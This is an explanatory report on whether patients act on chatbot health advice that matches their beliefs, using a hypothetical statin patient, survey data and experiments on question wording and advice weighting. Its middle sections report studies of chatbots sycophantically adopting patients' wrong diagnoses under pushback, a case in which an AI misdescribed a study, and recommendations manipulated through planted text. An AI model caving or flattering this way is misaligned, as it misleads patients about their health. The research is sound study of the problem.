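# How readily patients act on chatbot health recommendations that match their prior beliefs

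## Who asks chatbots about health, and what acting on advice means

An AI chatbot is a conversational program that runs on a large language model, a system trained on a vast body of text to produce prose. Examples include ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the AI tools in search engines that answer in prose. People now ask these programs health questions that they once asked a search engine, a relative or a doctor. Many already have a prior belief, a view about what is wrong with them or about which treatments are good and bad. Belief-matching advice is advice that agrees with such a view, whether or not it is correct. If patients act on it more readily than on advice that contradicts their beliefs, a chatbot could reinforce mistakes that a doctor would have caught, and anyone who tampered with its answers could steer some patients more easily than others.

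In a hypothetical example, a doctor prescribes a 60-year-old woman a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and with it the risk of heart attack and stroke. She suspects that statins are harmful and asks a chatbot whether she could take a herbal capsule instead.

### How many people ask, and about what

KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, polled 1,343 US adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. The poll found that 29% had done so for physical health and 16% for mental health. Far more people had gone to a health professional (80%) or a search engine (68%).

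Gallup got a lower figure in a survey with West Health, a family of nonprofits that works on aging and the cost of care. They surveyed 5,660 adults between late October and late December 2025 and found that 25% had used AI for health information or advice (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). West Health estimates that this represents more than 66 million people (*Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of*, 2026). The highest of the three figures, 34%, comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026. It is the share who ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026).

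Symptoms are at or near the top of every list of topics. Questions about treatments, like the statin patient's, are only a little less common. Kikuchi and colleagues report that 22% of adults use chatbots to get information about treatments, and KFF found that 19% had used AI in the past year to understand or compare treatment options for a physical problem. On West Health-Gallup's results page *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, 18% of adults had asked about medication side effects within the past 30 days. None of these lists includes herbs or supplements, so the polls can't show how common her exact question is. Their published results also don't separate people who had already made up their minds from people who had not.

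In KFF's poll, 65% of AI health users said getting information quickly was a major reason for asking, and 36% said the same of looking things up in private. The cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for 19%. West Health reports that 21% of recent users turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. A patient who expects her doctor to dismiss her worry about statins would have a similar reason to ask a chatbot.

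Chatbot use for health, however, falls with age. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 44% of adults under 30 use chatbots for health, compared with 32% of those aged 50 to 64 and 17% of those 65 and over. The oldest group, so far the least likely to ask, also has the most long-term prescriptions that they could stop taking.

### Why the polls disagree

KFF and Pew have each also asked how often people use AI for health information. In May 2026, 29% of respondents told KFF (2026) that they used it for health information and advice at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports that 22% of adults were getting health information from chatbots at least sometimes in October 2025.

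| Source | Fieldwork | What counted as use | Period | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | Oct 2025 | Getting health information from chatbots "at least sometimes" | None | 22% |
| Raynes and Maese, for Gallup | Oct–Dec 2025 | Having used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | None stated | 25% |
| KFF | Feb–Mar 2026 | Seeking physical or mental health information or advice from AI | Past year | 32% |
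| KFF | May 2026 | Using AI for health information at least monthly | Current habit | 29% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues, for Pew | June 2026 | Using chatbots for any of eight listed health reasons | "Ever" | 34% |

Differences in wording probably explain most of the gap between Pew's 22% in October and its 34% the following June. In October, respondents chose from a frequency scale, and someone who had asked a chatbot about a rash once might well not have answered "sometimes". In June, they answered eight prompts, and a single yes was enough to be counted. The surveys drew on the same panel eight months apart, and some of the rise must be real growth. But KFF's monthly measure rose 12 points over about two years, a pace that would add only about four points in eight months.

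Gallup's 25% is hard to interpret. *Why so many Americans are using AI for health guidance* (Swenson and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes it as use within the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese give no period, and the survey's other numbers are hard to reconcile with a 30-day reading. In the 30-day results, 24% of all adults had asked AI about nutrition or exercise, as had 59% of recent AI health users. These figures are consistent only if recent users make up about 41% of adults (0.24 divided by 0.59). The same calculation for physical symptoms, using 23% and 58%, gives 40%. So more people had asked AI about some health topic in the past month than said they had used it for health at all. The most likely reason is that people who ask for a meal plan don't think of it as healthcare until they see it listed in a survey.

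The surveys' percentages also describe different groups. Pew asked about its eight reasons for using chatbots only among the 51% of adults who use them. In the detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026), 50% of these users turn to chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, while Kikuchi and colleagues report 25% because they count all adults. Both figures are correct. Gallup also counted more kinds of tools than Pew. In West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 61% of recent users had used a general chatbot, 55% an AI tool within a web search and 17% a wearable device with AI features. Someone who only reads the AI summary above search results might therefore answer yes to Gallup and no to Pew.

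The companies' own figures are higher. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week, and *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) puts the weekly number above 300 million. Both figures are worldwide. For the United States, the January report cites a company survey in which three in five adults had used AI for their health or healthcare within three months, nearly double KFF's figure for a whole year. OpenAI's definition of healthcare includes bills, claims and insurance denials, which may explain part of the difference. The independent range is safer, at a quarter to a third of US adults, or perhaps two in five if diet and exercise are included.

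### From belief to outcome

Asking is a long way from acting. The statin patient's case, if it runs its full course, goes like this:

1. Belief: she thinks that statins do more harm than good.
2. Question: she asks the chatbot for something natural to take instead, and her wording may give her opinion away.
3. Answer: the chatbot replies, say, that the capsule lowers cholesterol about as well as a statin.
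4. Judgement: she decides how far to credit the reply.
5. Intention: she makes up her mind to stop the statin and buy the capsules.
6. Action: she does so, or the plan comes to nothing and she goes on taking her tablets.
7. Disclosure: she tells her doctor about the capsules and the chatbot, or keeps quiet.
8. Outcome: her cholesterol rises or it doesn't, and years later she has a heart attack or she doesn't.

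Some patients believe a chatbot's answer but don't intend to act on it, and others intend to act but never do. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the patients who got this answer believed it, half of those intended to act on it, and half of those did. One in eight would have followed the advice, and a study that measured only belief would have overstated the effect fourfold. Patients can also tell their doctor before acting rather than afterwards, which gives the doctor a chance to dissuade them.

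Patients' beliefs can also lead them to act without any advice. A patient who stops taking a statin after a chatbot agrees with her might have stopped anyway. This is the main difficulty in the subject, because patients who receive belief-matching advice are by definition those who already leaned that way. Even if a high proportion of them follow the advice, that doesn't show that it changed what any of them did.

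Two tendencies can push the outcome toward her belief. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and credit information that supports what one already believes. It can shape her question, and it can shape her judgement when she skims the chatbot's warning about stopping a prescribed drug and remembers the sentence about plants. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. A chatbot that tells her muscle pain is a known side effect of statins is not being sycophantic, because the statement is true. The two tendencies can reinforce each other, since a loaded question may draw an agreeable answer that she is then quick to credit.

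The capsule is complementary medicine if she takes it alongside the statin and alternative medicine if she takes it instead. Taken alongside the statin, the herb might interact with the drug, or she might be paying for something that doesn't work. If she replaces the statin, she loses whatever protection it gave her. If a chatbot recommended the capsule as an addition and she used it as a replacement, a researcher who asked only whether she took the herb would record that she had followed the advice.

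### Four meanings of "following"

When researchers write that patients follow chatbot advice, they may mean that patients rated the advice credible, said they would act on it, said they had acted on it, or were observed acting on it. These are listed from weakest to strongest as evidence of behavior.

A credibility rating measures people's judgement of a source, not whether they act on its advice. In *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information*, West Health-Gallup asked about AI health information in general and offered five answers, with a neutral one in the middle. Among recent users, 33% trusted it, 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34% distrusted it. KFF counted people who trust AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, and got 69% among those who had used AI for physical health. The gap between 33% and 69% on such similar questions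 clearly owes a lot to how the pollsters asked. These ratings are a poor guide to whether the statin patient will stop her tablets, because she could have a low opinion of chatbots in general and still act on the one answer she liked.

Stated intention is closer to action because it concerns the patient's own conduct. A researcher might show volunteers an answer about herbs and statins and ask how likely they would be to follow it. Saying "very likely" commits them to nothing. Unlike the real patient, many of them have no statin at home and won't have to explain their decision to a doctor. Even a sincere intention can fade before the herbal capsules arrive.

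Self-reported action is what people say they have already done. In West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*, 14% of recent users said that in the past 30 days they had not gone to a provider they "otherwise would have seen" because of information or advice from AI. That is better evidence than any rating of trust, but respondents have to remember a visit they didn't make, guess what would have happened without the chatbot, and name the cause. The statin patient could get any of these wrong. She might also hide from an interviewer that she had stopped a prescribed drug, or credit the chatbot with a decision she had made weeks before.

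Observing what a patient does avoids relying on her own account, which her memory or her wish to look sensible can distort. Pharmacy records would show whether she refilled the prescription, and a blood test would show whether her cholesterol had risen. Some of these measures are stronger evidence than others, since a refill proves only that she collected the tablets, and she may not have taken them.

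This ranking concerns behavior, not causes. Records might show that a patient asked the chatbot in February and stopped her statin in March, without showing whether she would have stopped anyway. To find out, a researcher has to assign patients at random to different answers and compare what they do. If such an experiment measures only intention, it can be good evidence on whether agreement with a prior belief makes a difference, but poor evidence on how many patients stop taking their statin. Random assignment combined with observed action would answer both questions, but it would be unethical to give real patients an answer that might lead them to stop a drug they need.

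### Wrong advice and manipulated advice

Suppose again that the chatbot falsely tells her the capsule works as well as a statin. If the model picked up the claim from bad web pages, or produced it because her question leaned that way, the advice is merely wrong. If the capsule's maker planted text for the chatbot to find, or the chatbot's operator instructed it to favor a sponsor, the advice could be worded identically but is a manipulated recommendation, meaning that a third party or the operator deliberately altered it for its own ends.

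Manipulated advice can be distinguished from ordinary error by its pattern across many patients. A manipulator's errors all favor the same product or cause, while ordinary errors can point in any direction, though sycophancy tends to push them toward what each user already believes. Manipulated advice may also be true, since the chatbot's maker may only want its own brand named ahead of equivalent ones. A chatbot that flatters users because its developer trained it on their approval is harder to classify. The developer gains from contented users, but nobody set out to change what the chatbot tells people about statins, so its flattery counts as error rather than manipulation.

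Either kind of advice does counterfactual harm, meaning harm that would not have happened without it, only if it changes what the patient does. If she had already decided to throw the statin away, a planted answer would cost her about the price of the capsules, so the main concern is a patient who was still undecided.

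## How a patient's belief shapes the question and the chatbot's answer

The undecided statin patient still leans one way, and she can convey this to the chatbot in the wording of her first question or in her reply to an answer that disappoints her. Researchers have studied question wording mostly with people using search engines and replies mostly with simulated patients, so combining the findings takes some guesswork.

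### How beliefs slant the question

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Leung and Urminsky propose that people word searches to fit what they already believe, the search tool returns the results most relevant to those words, and those results leave the belief largely unchanged.

In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, including the health effects of caffeine, and wrote search terms they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis scored the caffeine terms from 1 (more about health risks) to 7 (more about health benefits), and a quarter of them fell to one side of the midpoint. The correlation between belief and slant, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.13 for caffeine and at most 0.24 for the other topics. In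 another study, 713 people each chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation was 0.34. This second study is closer to the statin patient's situation, since she is asking about her own tablets. Even so, belief accounted for only about 12% of the variation in slant (0.34 squared), and under 2% for caffeine.

In the food and drink study, only 8% of participants said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed, and the correlation barely changed, to 0.31, when Leung and Urminsky excluded this group. Some of the others may not have noticed or admitted this motive. But a patient who types "natural alternative to statins" could sincerely think she is asking an open question, even though her wording implies that she needs an alternative and that a natural one exists.

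Patients can express more of their opinion in a chat message than in a search box. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that about 23% of messages asking for treatment recommendations were leading questions. Of the conversations with at least one request for treatment recommendations, about 33% contained a leading question. Users often asked these questions after they had already asked about treatment once. A language model labeled the messages, and a human annotator who checked 100 of them judged 88% of the labels correct. The 23% and 33% figures don't measure how often users were wrong, because a patient can ask a leading question about the right treatment.

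People who slant their searches seem to do so whichever tool they use. In *When the source is a bot*, the 16 participants who showed confirmation bias when they used Google showed it again with Bing Chat. One of them, who already thought people should use only reusable utensils, found too little against bamboo ones and typed "bamboo utensils disadvantages". Participants in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a chatbot by asking about things they already knew, to see whether its answers matched. If the statin patient tested a chatbot this way on a mistaken belief, it would pass only if it repeated her mistake.

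### What a slanted question brings back

People who word their questions differently also tend to hold different beliefs already. To isolate the effect of the wording, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned people to google either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Those who searched for benefits ended up 1.08 standard deviations more favorable to caffeine than those who searched for risks, a large gap. In a follow-up, 251 people saw identical results but thought they came from different searches. Their beliefs didn't differ, so the content of the results had changed people's beliefs in the first study.

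The researchers then replaced Google with ChatGPT. They showed 774 people an answer from GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, to one of two opposed queries about caffeine, gas prices, crime or nuclear energy. The gaps on the three non-health topics were 0.50 to 0.53 standard deviations. For caffeine, the paper reports a gap of 0.1 and a p-value below 0.001, which can't both be right. With roughly 190 readers per topic, a gap of 0.1 would be indistinguishable from chance, and a p-value below 0.001 would require a gap of nearly 0.5. The 0.1 is probably a misprint, in which case the caffeine answers influenced people at least about as much as the others did.

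Another of the paper's effect sizes needs correcting. People named a food or drink they were unsure about and searched for it on an engine built by the researchers, which secretly returned results about either its benefits or its risks. Average beliefs in the two groups were 4.30 and 3.62 on a seven-point scale. The paper gives this gap as 1.97 standard deviations, but 1.97 looks like the standard deviation itself. Dividing the difference of 0.68 by 1.97 gives 0.35 standard deviations, which is also what the paper's t-statistic implies. This modest shift is probably the best guide to what happens when people look up their own health questions.

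ChatGPT's answers on caffeine did mention the other side. In *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), a Chicago Booth Review podcast interview, Urminsky said the answers usually gave perhaps three detailed paragraphs favoring the view implied by the question, followed by a caveat. Readers seem to have given the caveat little weight compared with the paragraphs. A statin patient who asked about natural alternatives could get a similar answer, with every sentence true but the warning about stopping her tablets left to the end.

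Leung and Urminsky also observed one real choice. They had 346 undergraduates in the Netherlands google either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then pick an energy drink to take home. The caffeinated drink was chosen by 52% of those who searched for benefits and 36% of those who searched for risks. The study randomly assigned the students and observed what they did, but the stakes were low, the students used Google rather than a chatbot, and the researchers chose the search terms.

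The effect was much smaller when people chose their own words. In a study of 751 people, half searched for caffeine's health effects in their own terms and half used the balanced phrase "caffeine health benefits and risks". Among those who used their own terms, a person who started one point more favorable to caffeine finished 0.64 points more favorable. The slant of the search term accounted for only 0.045 of those 0.64 points, or about 7%. Among those who used the balanced phrase, the final difference was still 0.55 points, about 14% smaller. The wording therefore explains between about 7% and 14% of the belief's persistence.

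So most of the persistence has another cause, and we can't tell which from the study. Some people may have skimmed past whatever they disliked. Others may have read about caffeine for years and had good reason not to change their minds over one page of results. The statin patient would probably still have doubts even after asking a neutral question.

Searching for support for a belief can weaken that belief. *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?* tested online search on misinformation unrelated to health and found that searching reduced false belief on average, whatever the searcher's goal. Belief fell most among people who were inclined to believe the claim and were told to look for support. They may have found little. Caffeine is different, because many reputable pages cover both its benefits and its risks. Statins are similar to caffeine, because they have real side effects that reputable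 sites describe.

### Why chatbots tend to agree

A search engine returns pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes a new answer each time and the user can argue with it. *Generative artificial intelligence–mediated confirmation bias in health information seeking* calls this back-and-forth the main difference between the two, because users can steer the answer toward what they prefer without starting a new search. Two parts of a chatbot's training make this steering easier.

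The first part of training teaches the model to predict what text is likely to come next. Text that follows a question about the dangers of statins is mostly about dangers, so the model tends to write about dangers too. This step does not reward flattery. It works much like a search engine matching pages to keywords. The answer can be slanted even if everything in it is true.

The second part is training on human approval (reinforcement learning from human feedback). People compare or rate the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If raters even slightly prefer, some of the time, an answer that agrees with them to a more accurate one that doesn't, the adjustment favors agreement. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, give this as part of the reason for sycophancy.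 *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which users consistently trusted and preferred sycophantic chatbots over others.

The problem is worse in medicine because patients rate an answer long before they could know whether it was good. The statin patient can click the thumbs-up as soon as she reads that the capsule works, but the heart attack that would prove the answer wrong might be ten years off. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) warn in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* that feedback from patients with mistaken beliefs could reward answers that confirm those beliefs. They recommend that developers rely on professional supervision instead.

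### How often chatbots give way

In 2025 Joe Riley, an elderly man with chronic lymphocytic leukemia, concluded from an AI tool that he had a rare complication and that his oncologist's treatment would make it worse. He refused the treatment. The AI had cited a study but misdescribed it, and when Riley's son consulted two doctors who had written the study, both contradicted the AI. Riley agreed to the treatment too late and died of the cancer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) retells the case from a New York Times report. It describes the AI both as convincing Riley and as reinforcing what he believed, so it is hard to tell how much of the idea was his to begin with.

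They then measured how readily chatbots change a diagnosis to suit a patient. They took 1,391 written cases from two sets of diagnostic problems and rewrote each as a first-person description by the patient. One of nine language models played the clinician and listed its five most likely diagnoses in order. Another model played the patient, who insisted on their own diagnosis for three more turns. The patient never added a symptom or test result, so the clinician model had no medical reason to move toward the patient's view.

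The researchers varied how wrong the patient was. Some patients named the correct diagnosis. Others named a close but wrong one, an unrelated disease, an unrelated organ, or an invented condition such as "Avernex syndrome". They also varied the manner of arguing:

- The Anxious Self-Researcher had read alarming things online.
- The Diagnosis Avoider couldn't face the chatbot's diagnosis and wanted a milder one.
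- The Cross-AI Challenger said that other AI systems disagreed.
- The Rare Disease Claimer described years of dismissal by doctors.

Two further patients, who served as controls, named no diagnosis at all. One asked only practical questions, and the other expressed a vague doubt.

On average, the clinician models ranked the patient's wrong diagnosis first at the end of 23.2% of conversations, excluding those with patients who blamed an organ, since an organ can't match a diagnosis. The average rose to 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was close to the correct one. The Rare Disease Claimer's diagnosis ended up first most often, in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three patient types. This is worrying for people who turn to AI because a doctor has dismissed them.

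The 23.2% is a poor estimate of what a typical patient would encounter, though, because seven of the nine models were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and some were small and old. The other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are the models behind the free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants. Sonnet 5 adopted a close wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and Luna in 15.7%. Sonnet 5 accepted none of the invented conditions and Luna accepted 2.8%, while Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, accepted half.

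When a patient insisted on a close but wrong diagnosis, Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations and Sonnet 5 in 29.5%. They often switched to a third disease that nobody had mentioned, so counting only switches to the patient's own diagnosis misses much of the harm. Some of these changes would have happened without the patient's insistence, because both models also changed their answers when patients only asked practical questions. After subtracting the rate of those changes, the increase from the patient's insistence was nearly the same for both models, between 21 and 22 percentage points.

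The vague doubter, who said little more than "are you sure?", got the chatbot to change its leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. Only the Rare Disease Claimer did so more often. Much of the apparent agreement with patients' beliefs may therefore come from the chatbot dropping its own answer when challenged, with the patient's suggestion as a ready alternative. A patient with no theory of her own could lead the chatbot to drop a correct answer just by sounding unhappy.

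When patients who were right pushed back, the model sometimes changed a wrong diagnosis to the correct one. This happened in 6.7% of such conversations with Sonnet 5 and 51.9% with Llama-3.1-8B. Eight of the nine models adopted patients' correct beliefs more often than their incorrect ones, although the difference was small for two of them. A chatbot that never changed its answer would leave these patients with a wrong diagnosis, so eliminating all switching is the wrong goal.

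### Why other tests give different rates

Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found far less sycophancy. They asked five open-weight models 500 medical questions from US National Institutes of Health websites, and the user made a false claim either in the first message or in reply to a correct answer. When the user spoke as a layperson, the models agreed with the false claim 2.01% of the time if it was in the first message and 5.05% if it was in a reply. The rate for replies rose to 9.01% when the user claimed to be a physician.

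Ping and colleagues probably got a different rate from Manoranjan and colleagues mostly because they asked different questions. Diagnosing a difficult case from a description is uncertain, and even Sonnet 5, the most accurate of the nine models, started with the right answer in only 60.3% of the exam-style cases. Ping and colleagues asked for established medical information, challenged the model once instead of three times, and counted challenges only where the first answer had been correct. Their rate also varied more between questions than between models. The statin patient's question about replacing the drug with a herbal capsule is closer to the ones they asked, so a rate in the low single digits is a more plausible starting point for this patient than 23%.

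Her question could still be harder than most, because the right answer may be that no herbal product is suitable. Guo and colleagues tested 17 models by offering them wrong answers one at a time. On difficult clinical cases, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower than when it saw all the options at once if it had a correct diagnosis to keep, and 29.5 points lower if the correct response was "none of the above". A patient who suggests one capsule after another creates much the same situation, because the chatbot has to keep rejecting them.

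Zuo and colleagues ran an earlier version of this research on models from the GPT-4o generation, which is now mainly of historical interest. Their simulated patient believed in a wrong diagnosis and stressed the facts that supported it, but still reported the contrary facts. Accuracy on 1,273 exam questions was lower than with a neutral patient by 7.0 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 39.0 for GPT-3.5, which did no better than random guessing. The share of errors that matched the patient's belief ranged from 46.7% to 81.0%, whereas chance would produce a third, because each question had three wrong options.

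These results aren't comparable with the newer ones, and neither paper shows whether chatbots have become more or less sycophantic since 2024. Sonnet 5 and Luna each lost about 12 points on questions from the same exam collection, more than GPT-4o did, but the studies tested the models differently. Zuo and colleagues let the models choose from four options after a conversation, while Manoranjan and colleagues made them name the disease unaided and then had the patient argue against it.

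All the patients in these four sets of tests were simulated. They used clinical terms that few laypeople would know, and in the tests by Manoranjan and colleagues and by Zuo and colleagues they never gave up arguing. Zuo and colleagues say their design may overstate the effect for many ordinary conversations. Real patients may mention their belief only in passing, or leave out the symptom that points to the right answer, which no simulated patient did. Manoranjan and colleagues also switched off the models' thinking modes, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, so their rates may not hold for people who leave those modes on.

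### One question from start to finish

Suppose the statin patient types, "What natural supplement can I take instead of a statin? They wreck your muscles." A neutral version would be "Should I take a statin or a herbal supplement for my cholesterol?" Instead, she asks for a product, assumes she will stop the tablets, and exaggerates a real side effect.

The chatbot might answer with several paragraphs on supplements that people take for cholesterol, and a last line advising her to talk to her doctor before stopping the statin. It has answered her question and hasn't yet agreed with anything false. But going by Leung and Urminsky's results, she is likely to view supplements somewhat more favorably than if she had asked the neutral version.

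A better answer would start by saying that none of the supplements is a proven substitute for her statin, and that her doctor can change the dose or the drug if her muscles hurt. She doesn't like this and replies that her doctor never listens, that she has researched it for months, and that she is sure the capsule works, but she offers no new evidence. The chatbot may keep to its answer, or it may be sycophantic and say that the capsule could be a reasonable choice for someone in her position.

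One in three treatment conversations contains a leading question. If the chatbot gives way in between 2% of those conversations (Ping and colleagues' rate for laypeople's first messages) and 16% (Luna's rate for close wrong diagnoses), it would endorse the user's mistake in roughly 0.7% to 5% of all treatment conversations. This range is too high in one respect, because many leading questions contain no mistake, but it also leaves out answers that are slanted but true, which are probably more common. With tens of millions of Americans asking, even 1% would be a large number of people. These figures don't measure how much an agreeable answer adds to what users already thought, which is a question about human judgement.

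### Remedies tested so far

The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to give a broader answer. Leung and Urminsky had 793 people ask one of two ChatGPT-based chatbots how age affects mental abilities. One version gave the most relevant answer to each person's question. The other was told to cover pros and cons and several perspectives in about the same number of words. People who used the broad version were more positive afterward about how age affects the mind, averaging 3.98 versus 3.40, and found the answers just as useful and relevant. The topic wasn't health, and the study compared the two groups' average beliefs after reading, so it doesn't show that the people with the firmest views changed their minds.

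A chatbot can also rewrite the question before answering it. An early AI version of Microsoft's Bing sometimes turned "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons", and Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that the effect of slanted wording disappeared on the topics where Bing did this. Bing didn't do it consistently, and the effect persisted for caffeine. Relying on users to correct for slanted wording worked less well. When Leung and Urminsky asked people before a search to imagine what the opposite search would have led them to believe, the gap in beliefs between the two sides fell by about half. Having people run a second search made no significant difference.

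Broad answers carry a risk when the evidence is one-sided. Leung and Urminsky acknowledge that broadening can expose some users to misinformation they would not have seen with a narrow search. Giving the capsule and the statin equal space would suggest that they were equally well supported. A good answer for her would cover both options and make clear which has the better evidence.

Zuo and colleagues tried something similar by changing the models' instructions. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with the biased patient by 2.5 to 5.5 points in all six. Telling them to watch for bias in what the patient said gave mixed results, and telling them to separate objective from subjective information step by step made four of the six worse.

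Zuo and colleagues had more success with a separate reasoning model. One chatbot talked to the patient, and then o1-mini, an OpenAI model designed to work through problems at length, chose the diagnosis from the transcript. Accuracy with the biased patient rose by 10 to 39 points for five of the six chatbots. Much of that gain came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis in general, since accuracy with the neutral patient also rose. A fairer measure of resistance to the patient's bias is how much accuracy each arrangement still lost when the patient was biased, which can be calculated from the reported accuracies.

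| Chatbot that talked to the patient | Points lost to bias when it also chose the diagnosis | Points lost when o1-mini chose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 19.5 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 22.0 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 39.0 | 14.8 |

The second model cut the loss by roughly half for the weaker chatbots but increased it for GPT-4o. When o1-mini conducted the whole conversation itself, it lost only 2.1 points, so some of the bias must have passed through the other chatbots' transcripts, and having a better model make the final judgement doesn't fully remove it.

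Medical fine-tuning (further training on medical material) also helped. Manoranjan and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, a medical model built on the same base. When the patient pressed a wrong diagnosis that was close to the right one, Gemma changed its answer in 79.2% of conversations and MedGemma in 48.3%. But MedGemma still accepted about a quarter of the invented diseases, and both general-purpose free-tier models did better. A single pair of models is weak evidence that fine-tuning would improve the chatbots patients actually use.

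Ping and colleagues went further and put the verified answer into the model's standing instructions, which the user doesn't see. That cut the rate of sycophancy from 3.73% to 1.34% when the false claim came in the first message, but only from 7.80% to 6.30% when the user challenged an answer the model had already given. Supplying the facts would therefore help the statin patient more if her first question contained the false claim than if she disputed the model's answer afterwards.

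## How people weigh a chatbot's advice against doctors, websites and their own judgement

The statin patient has to weigh the chatbot's answer against what her doctor told her, what she has read elsewhere and what she already believed. Psychologists usually study this kind of choice by asking people to estimate a number, showing them someone else's estimate and letting them revise their own. Most people move only part of the way toward the other person's estimate.

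### Weight of advice

The standard measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the adviser's that the person moves after hearing the advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a patient thinks that statins cause muscle pain in 40 of every 100 people who take them, and the chatbot gives a figure of 10. (Both numbers are invented.) If she settles on 31, she has moved 9 of the 30 points between the two figures, so she has given the chatbot's advice a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the chatbot, and a weight of 1 means she adopted its figure.

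*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reports that studies typically find a mean weight on advice of about 0.3, and cites a warning from the psychologists Soll and Larrick that the mean can mislead. For example, if ten patients believe a figure is 40 and are advised that it is 10, the mean weight is 0.3 whether all ten move to 31 or three move to 10 and seven stay at 40. If patients keep taking their statins only when they believe the figure is below 20, none will continue in the first case and three will in the second. Stopping a drug is a yes-or-no decision, so we can't predict from the average weight alone how many patients will stop.

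The weight people give advice also depends on how far it is from their first estimate. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that the weight fell as the distance grew. *Effects of Distance between Initial Estimates and Advice on Advice Utilization* reports that people gave less weight both to distant advice and to very near advice, because they often kept their own answer when the advice was close to it. The absolute change in their estimates, however, kept growing with distance. For example, a weight of 0.3 on advice 30 points away moves an estimate 9 points, while a weight of 0.2 on advice 60 points away moves it 12. So a low weight for unwelcome advice doesn't mean that the advice had little effect, and a chatbot that flatly contradicts the statin patient might shift her further than one that mildly disagrees.

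The formula is undefined when advice matches the first estimate exactly, because the denominator is zero. This is a serious limitation here, since the main question is how belief-matching advice affects people. Such advice most likely changes their confidence instead of their estimate. *Effects of Distance* found that the closer advice was to people's own opinions, the more it validated those opinions, even when people gave it no weight in revising their estimates. A patient who already believed that statins were harmful could keep the same belief but become more determined to stop taking them. Landrum and colleagues have tested more directly how much agreement with a prior belief adds.

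Patients usually have more than one adviser. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes a 2007 study by Yaniv and Milyavsky in which people with several advisers tended to ignore the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. Suppose a patient's own estimate is 40 in 100, her doctor's is 5, a website's is 45 and the chatbot's, given in response to her leading question, is 35. If she drops the doctor's figure as the outlier and averages the other three, she returns to her original 40 and can feel that she has consulted widely.

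*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* found that people also discount advice more when they are confident in their first answer and have little trust in the adviser. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) had people estimate the calories in foods from other people's opinions. Participants who couldn't form their own estimate before seeing those opinions gave less weight to their own view and were more accurate. A patient who asks a chatbot before she has a theory is therefore probably easier to influence, for good or ill, than one who has spent months on the question. But estimating calories is very different from deciding about a prescribed drug, so these studies are better evidence of the general pattern than of how large the effects would be for her.

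### What the AI label does to trust

People seem to give a machine's advice less weight than a person's. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites research in which people adjusted their estimates less toward the same information when told the source was statistical than when told it was human.

*Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients' Trust* (Swain, Masic and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in Reis, Reis and Kunde's 2024 *Nature Medicine* study preferred medical advice from a human alone to advice from an AI chatbot or from a human and AI together. They considered the human-only advice more reliable and empathetic, and were more willing to follow it.

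Swain and colleagues ran a trial in May and June 2025 with 879 members of a patient panel at Erasmus MC, a Dutch academic hospital. Participants were randomly assigned to imagine photographing a mole with an app out of either concern or curiosity. Each then saw four simulated results: a high-risk and a low-risk result from AI alone, and one of each from AI supervised by a dermatologist. After each result, they rated their trust from 0 to 100 and said what they would do next.

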